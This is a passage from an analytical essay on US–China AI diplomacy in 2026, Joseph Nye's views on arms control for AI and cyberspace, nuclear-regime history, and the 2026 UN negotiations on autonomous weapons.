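MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. President Trump visited Beijing in May, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement.

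On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

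Later that week, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure much like the US–Russia cyber hotline that Nye described in 2014. Xiao had suggested emergency contact points three weeks before the summit, but the idea may not have come from track two talks, since other analysts had also proposed crisis mechanisms.

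The channel's practical value is hard to judge. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

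The two governments used different names for the new dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue".

A more important difference appeared after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carried his remarks. If he described the agreement accurately, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

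China's published account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. The two governments may therefore mean different things by human control, a problem the retired general hoped talks would address.

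Before the summit, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither his remarks afterwards nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of the dialogue, though both governments had promised one for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

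The rivalry continued throughout the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. The meeting went ahead anyway, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Nye would have seen this as competition and cooperation at the same time. A Chinese participant who thought safeguards encourage risk-taking, as seat belts might encourage speeding, might see the new restrictions as an example.

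### Should the talks resemble nuclear negotiations?

Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, had compared talks on AI to the Cold War's nuclear negotiations. Zheng Yongnian, a Chinese political scientist, objected to that model soon after the Geneva meeting. In Geopolitechs' *Zheng Yongnian*, a translated interview, he accepted that AI could bring the two countries into talks, as nuclear weapons once had. But he thought the nuclear talks had produced only a cautious "cold peace", and he hoped that AI talks would not repeat them.

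He argued that nuclear weapons mostly serve as a deterrent and are remote from daily life, while people use AI every day. AI also spreads easily, so neither country can shut the other out. Treating it purely as a tool of strategic competition would be a disaster for both. Zheng wanted the countries to learn from each other instead. In his comparison, the United States had built a powerful engine and China good brakes, and each needed more of what the other had.

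The argument also suits China's interests, since a government that objects to American chip controls would prefer talks about exchange to talks about restraint. But it is right that Nye's emphasis on military uses has a drawback. If generals and security officials dominate the talks, they may neglect consumer protection, medicine and other civilian matters on which the countries could learn from each other. Nye's own approach offers a way to avoid this. The Beijing group divided economic disputes into security issues, ordinary trade and a middle category for case-by-case negotiation, and governments could separate military AI from civilian AI in a similar way. The separation would be imperfect because, as Sullivan points out, the same model can advance research and help cause lethal harm.

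MacCarthy and Schonander also reject the arms-control model, but they want the talks to be more technical. Officials and experts would regularly compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining over concessions. Each country would act for its own reasons, as both did in the 2024 nuclear statement. Limits on releasing models might come after the exchanges had built some trust.

They go further than Nye by arguing that the talks should not aim even at shared norms. Nye thought norms were a large part of what rivals could achieve by cooperating. Technical exchanges could help officials recognise an accident as an accident, but they would not settle how much control a human must have over a weapon. That is a question about acceptable conduct, and neither government could rely on an answer unless both had agreed to it.

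## How likely did Nye think it was that states would coordinate on AI risk?

Nye never put a probability on international cooperation over AI. His writing suggests he expected agreement to come slowly and piecemeal, and formal arms control to be the hardest part. Most of the evidence comes from his work on nuclear weapons and cyberspace.

### What he said about AI arms control

Nye's most direct statement is in his August 2024 Arab News column, which he wrote after the Aspen Strategy Group's summer meeting on AI and national security. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks, he wrote, but "there was little optimism in Aspen about the prospects for AI arms control." He added that more than a decade of UN diplomacy had failed to produce a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. He wrote that the meeting's one major conclusion was that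 governments "need to pick up their pace".

The remark about optimism describes the group's mood. Nye probably shared some of the doubt, since he did not disagree with the remark and went on to mention the UN's failure. But he also wrote that nuclear precedents suggested some paths for AI, so he is unlikely to have thought the effort was hopeless.

The group was not unanimous either. Graham Allison, a Harvard colleague of Nye's, gave his own impressions of the meeting in *The National Insecurity of AI*. He wrote that many strategists thought discussing AI risks with China was "a fool's errand". He disagreed, because the United States and the Soviet Union had found "islands of shared interests" despite being deadly rivals. For example, each wanted the other's government to keep tight control over its nuclear weapons. When the Americans developed electronic locks that prevented a launch without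 the president's authorisation, they had an interest in the Soviets developing locks too.

Nye made no forecast in his other remarks. In Beijing in October 2023 he said that military AI would "require some cooperation", which is a claim about what states need to do, not what they will do. He called himself "guardedly optimistic" in the 2024 Project Syndicate interview, but he was talking about the future of the United States.

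Nye came closest to a forecast when writing about cyberspace. In his 2014 paper, he said it was impossible to predict which norms would develop, because the technology and states' interests were changing too quickly. He thought formal arms control might not be possible for cyber war, but that states might adopt "declaratory policy, confidence-building measures and rough rules of the road". Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about how it would use a weapon. If Nye thought the same about AI, he would have expected public statements and hotlines well before any treaty.

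### What nuclear history taught him

Nye's patience came largely from the nuclear record, in which governments took decades to build the arrangements that exist today.

| Year | Step | Years after the first bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | The United States proposes international control, which the Soviet Union rejects | 1 |
| 1957 | Governments found the IAEA | 12 |
| 1963 | The first arms control treaty, by Nye's count, bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 18 |
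| 1968 | States sign the NPT | 23 |
| 1978 | Leading exporters agree to hold back sensitive technology | 33 |
| 2003 | The United States launches a loose group of countries to stop nuclear trafficking | 58 |

President Kennedy feared that 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2024 there were nine. Nye credited the whole set of norms and institutions, though he acknowledged that none was perfect and that problems persisted with North Korea and Iran.

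He also thought that the fright of the Cuban missile crisis helped. In his 2024 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Nye recalled that Kennedy had reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and one in two. The timing supports him, since the crisis came in October 1962 and the test ban followed within a year. The exporters' agreement also came after a shock, India's nuclear test in 1974.

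This is only partly encouraging for AI. If governments learn mainly from near-disasters, they may not cooperate seriously until a frightening incident occurs, and that incident could be an actual disaster. It could also convince each side that it needs to move faster than the other.

In 2014 Nye judged that states' understanding of their interests in cyberspace was equivalent to "about the year 1960" in the nuclear age. They had lived with the technology for roughly 15 years, counting from the growth of the web in the late 1990s, but had not yet worked out what they wanted from each other. Taken literally, the comparison would put a first cyber arms control treaty in about 2017 and an equivalent of the NPT in about 2022. States agreed to neither, and they have often ignored the voluntary norms they did adopt. Nye meant the comparison loosely, but time alone is clearly not enough to produce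 a treaty.

Norms also don't fully explain why there are nine nuclear states rather than the 25 once forecast. The forecast may have been too high, and some countries had other reasons for restraint. In the Project Syndicate interview, Nye said the main threat of proliferation now came from declining confidence in American promises to defend allies. Some countries had evidently gone without nuclear weapons because the United States protected them with its own. It is hard to see what comparable protection a leading AI power could offer countries that gave up advanced AI.

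### Three explanations of why regimes form

In his 2014 paper, Nye set out three theories of why states create regimes. He thought they complemented each other, and he applied them to cyberspace. Any conclusion about AI drawn from them is an inference.

Realists argue that the most powerful state creates and maintains a regime. It gains the most from order, so it is willing to bear the burden and to discipline states that benefit without contributing. When its power declines, the regime becomes harder to maintain. On this theory, the prospects for an AI regime are poor. The experts at Aspen thought that China was only a year or two behind the United States, and a leader with so small an advantage can't easily impose rules on its rival and may be reluctant to limit itself.

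Nye considered this theory too simple. American dominance of nuclear technology ended long before the NPT, and he concluded that states can develop norms for a technology "even after monopolies" over it erode.

Liberal institutionalists put more weight on shared interests. They argue that states create institutions to make cooperation easier, because institutions supply information, monitor compliance and give grounds for penalising cheats. Nye thought this explained why there was a regime for domain names but not for espionage. The same reasoning suggests that rivals could cooperate against terrorists' use of AI before they agree to limit their own AI weapons. In his Arab News column, Nye cites a RAND estimate that recreating a virus similar to smallpox could cost as little as $100,000, while developing a complex vaccine could cost more than $1 billion. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains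 if AI makes it easier for a terrorist group to recreate such a virus.

Constructivists argue that states' interests change as scientists, companies and social movements alter how governments see a problem. The 1960 comparison rests on this theory, since it assumes that governments are still learning what they want. The theory is probably the most hopeful of the three for AI, but it doesn't indicate how long governments will take to learn, and what they learn may not favour restraint. Nye noted that Russian jamming in Ukraine had forced Ukrainian troops to program their devices to fire autonomously. An army with that experience is likely to value autonomous weapons more.

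Nye expected shared interests and changing ideas to explain the future of cyberspace better than theories of dominance. But in his 2023 Beijing speech he also said the effect of norms depends on the distribution of power, citing the UN's paralysis during the Cold War.

In the same speech, which Wang and colleagues transcribed, he compared world politics to chess on three boards. On the military board, only the United States could project power globally. Several economies of roughly equal weight shared the economic board. The bottom board held problems that cross borders outside governments' control, such as pandemics, and he thought it made no sense to count great powers there. He mentioned military AI alongside these cross-border threats, which makes cooperation look easier than it is, because military AI also affects the military board.

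But the Cold War example is less discouraging than Nye made it sound. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union paralysed much of the UN, yet the two still agreed to the test ban and the NPT. This suggests the United States and China might reach limited agreements on AI even while a general treaty remains out of reach.

The ban on biological weapons shows that countries give up a weapon more easily when it seems useless. Nye wrote in 2024 that when countries agreed to the ban in 1972, most people believed such weapons risked harming the side that used them. He worried that synthetic biology could remove this drawback by making it possible to target one group and spare another. Armed forces already want AI for intelligence, logistics and missile defence, so the ban is weak evidence of whether they would give it up. It is better evidence of whether they would give up particular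 uses they don't want, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi rejected in 2024.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Private companies, not governments, lead the development of AI. As Allison pointed out, they choose which models to train, which risks to accept and what to publish. So two presidents can reach an agreement without controlling everyone who has to carry it out. Allison also thought AI was advancing much faster than nuclear technology had, even in the years between the atomic and hydrogen bombs.

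This speed makes the nuclear timeline less reassuring. If counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, an 18-year wait would end in 2040 and a 23-year wait in 2045. Nye did not make this calculation, and the starting date is debatable, but the technology would change enormously during either wait.

In September 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). It is a collection of papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across most kinds of valuable work. The contributors broadly agreed that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, assumed that AGI could arrive by the early to mid-2030s, well before either date on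 the nuclear timetable.

According to Vaynman and Volpe, the difficulty depends on how easily an inspector can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Warships look different from cargo ships, so countries can count them from a distance. Nuclear technology's military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart, but it occupies a small niche, so an inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces.

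AI is difficult on both counts. The same software can manage a supply chain or coordinate a swarm of drones, and it runs throughout the economy and the military. To check that a country was keeping its promises, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and plans for using them. A rival could exploit that information, so the country would refuse access. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, and it could block a treaty even if both governments wanted one.

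They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" instead. Its members would make military AI systems recognisable, for example through watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The cartel resembles the clubs that Nye described in 2014. Its obvious weakness is that the markers identify only systems a country declares to be military, and a government that wanted to cheat would leave them off.

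Other contributors give reasons to think more limited cooperation is possible. James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. He worries more that it will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that rival governments share. Karl Mueller recommends a dialogue between the United States and China on reducing risks. He also observes that many people who predict dizzying technological change assume that relations between the two countries will stay exactly as they are.

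The experts at a Perry World House conference in October 2025 gave advice close to Nye's on cyberspace. According to Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, they recommended starting where interests overlap most, such as avoiding catastrophes and making systems reliable, and expected confidence-building measures to have the best chance there. They also wanted governments to specify which uses of AI they meant to regulate, because a policy for all AI would be too broad.

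### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The negotiations that Nye cited in 2024 have not produced a ban. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Halfway through the conference, 98 states had backed one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

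*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries prevailed over the majority by weakening a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

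The convention's 128 members will keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). They may propose either binding or optional rules. Tired negotiators said this was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

The outcome bears out Nye's point about norms and power. Support from most countries was not enough when two major military powers resisted. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. That would get around the veto, but the resulting treaty might not cover the countries that had used the veto.

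After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that same week, Bessent reported an understanding on military AI, with no treaty or announced way to check compliance. That understanding is much closer to what Nye expected in 2014 for cyber conflict than to the treaty on AI in warfare that he reportedly wanted in 2018.
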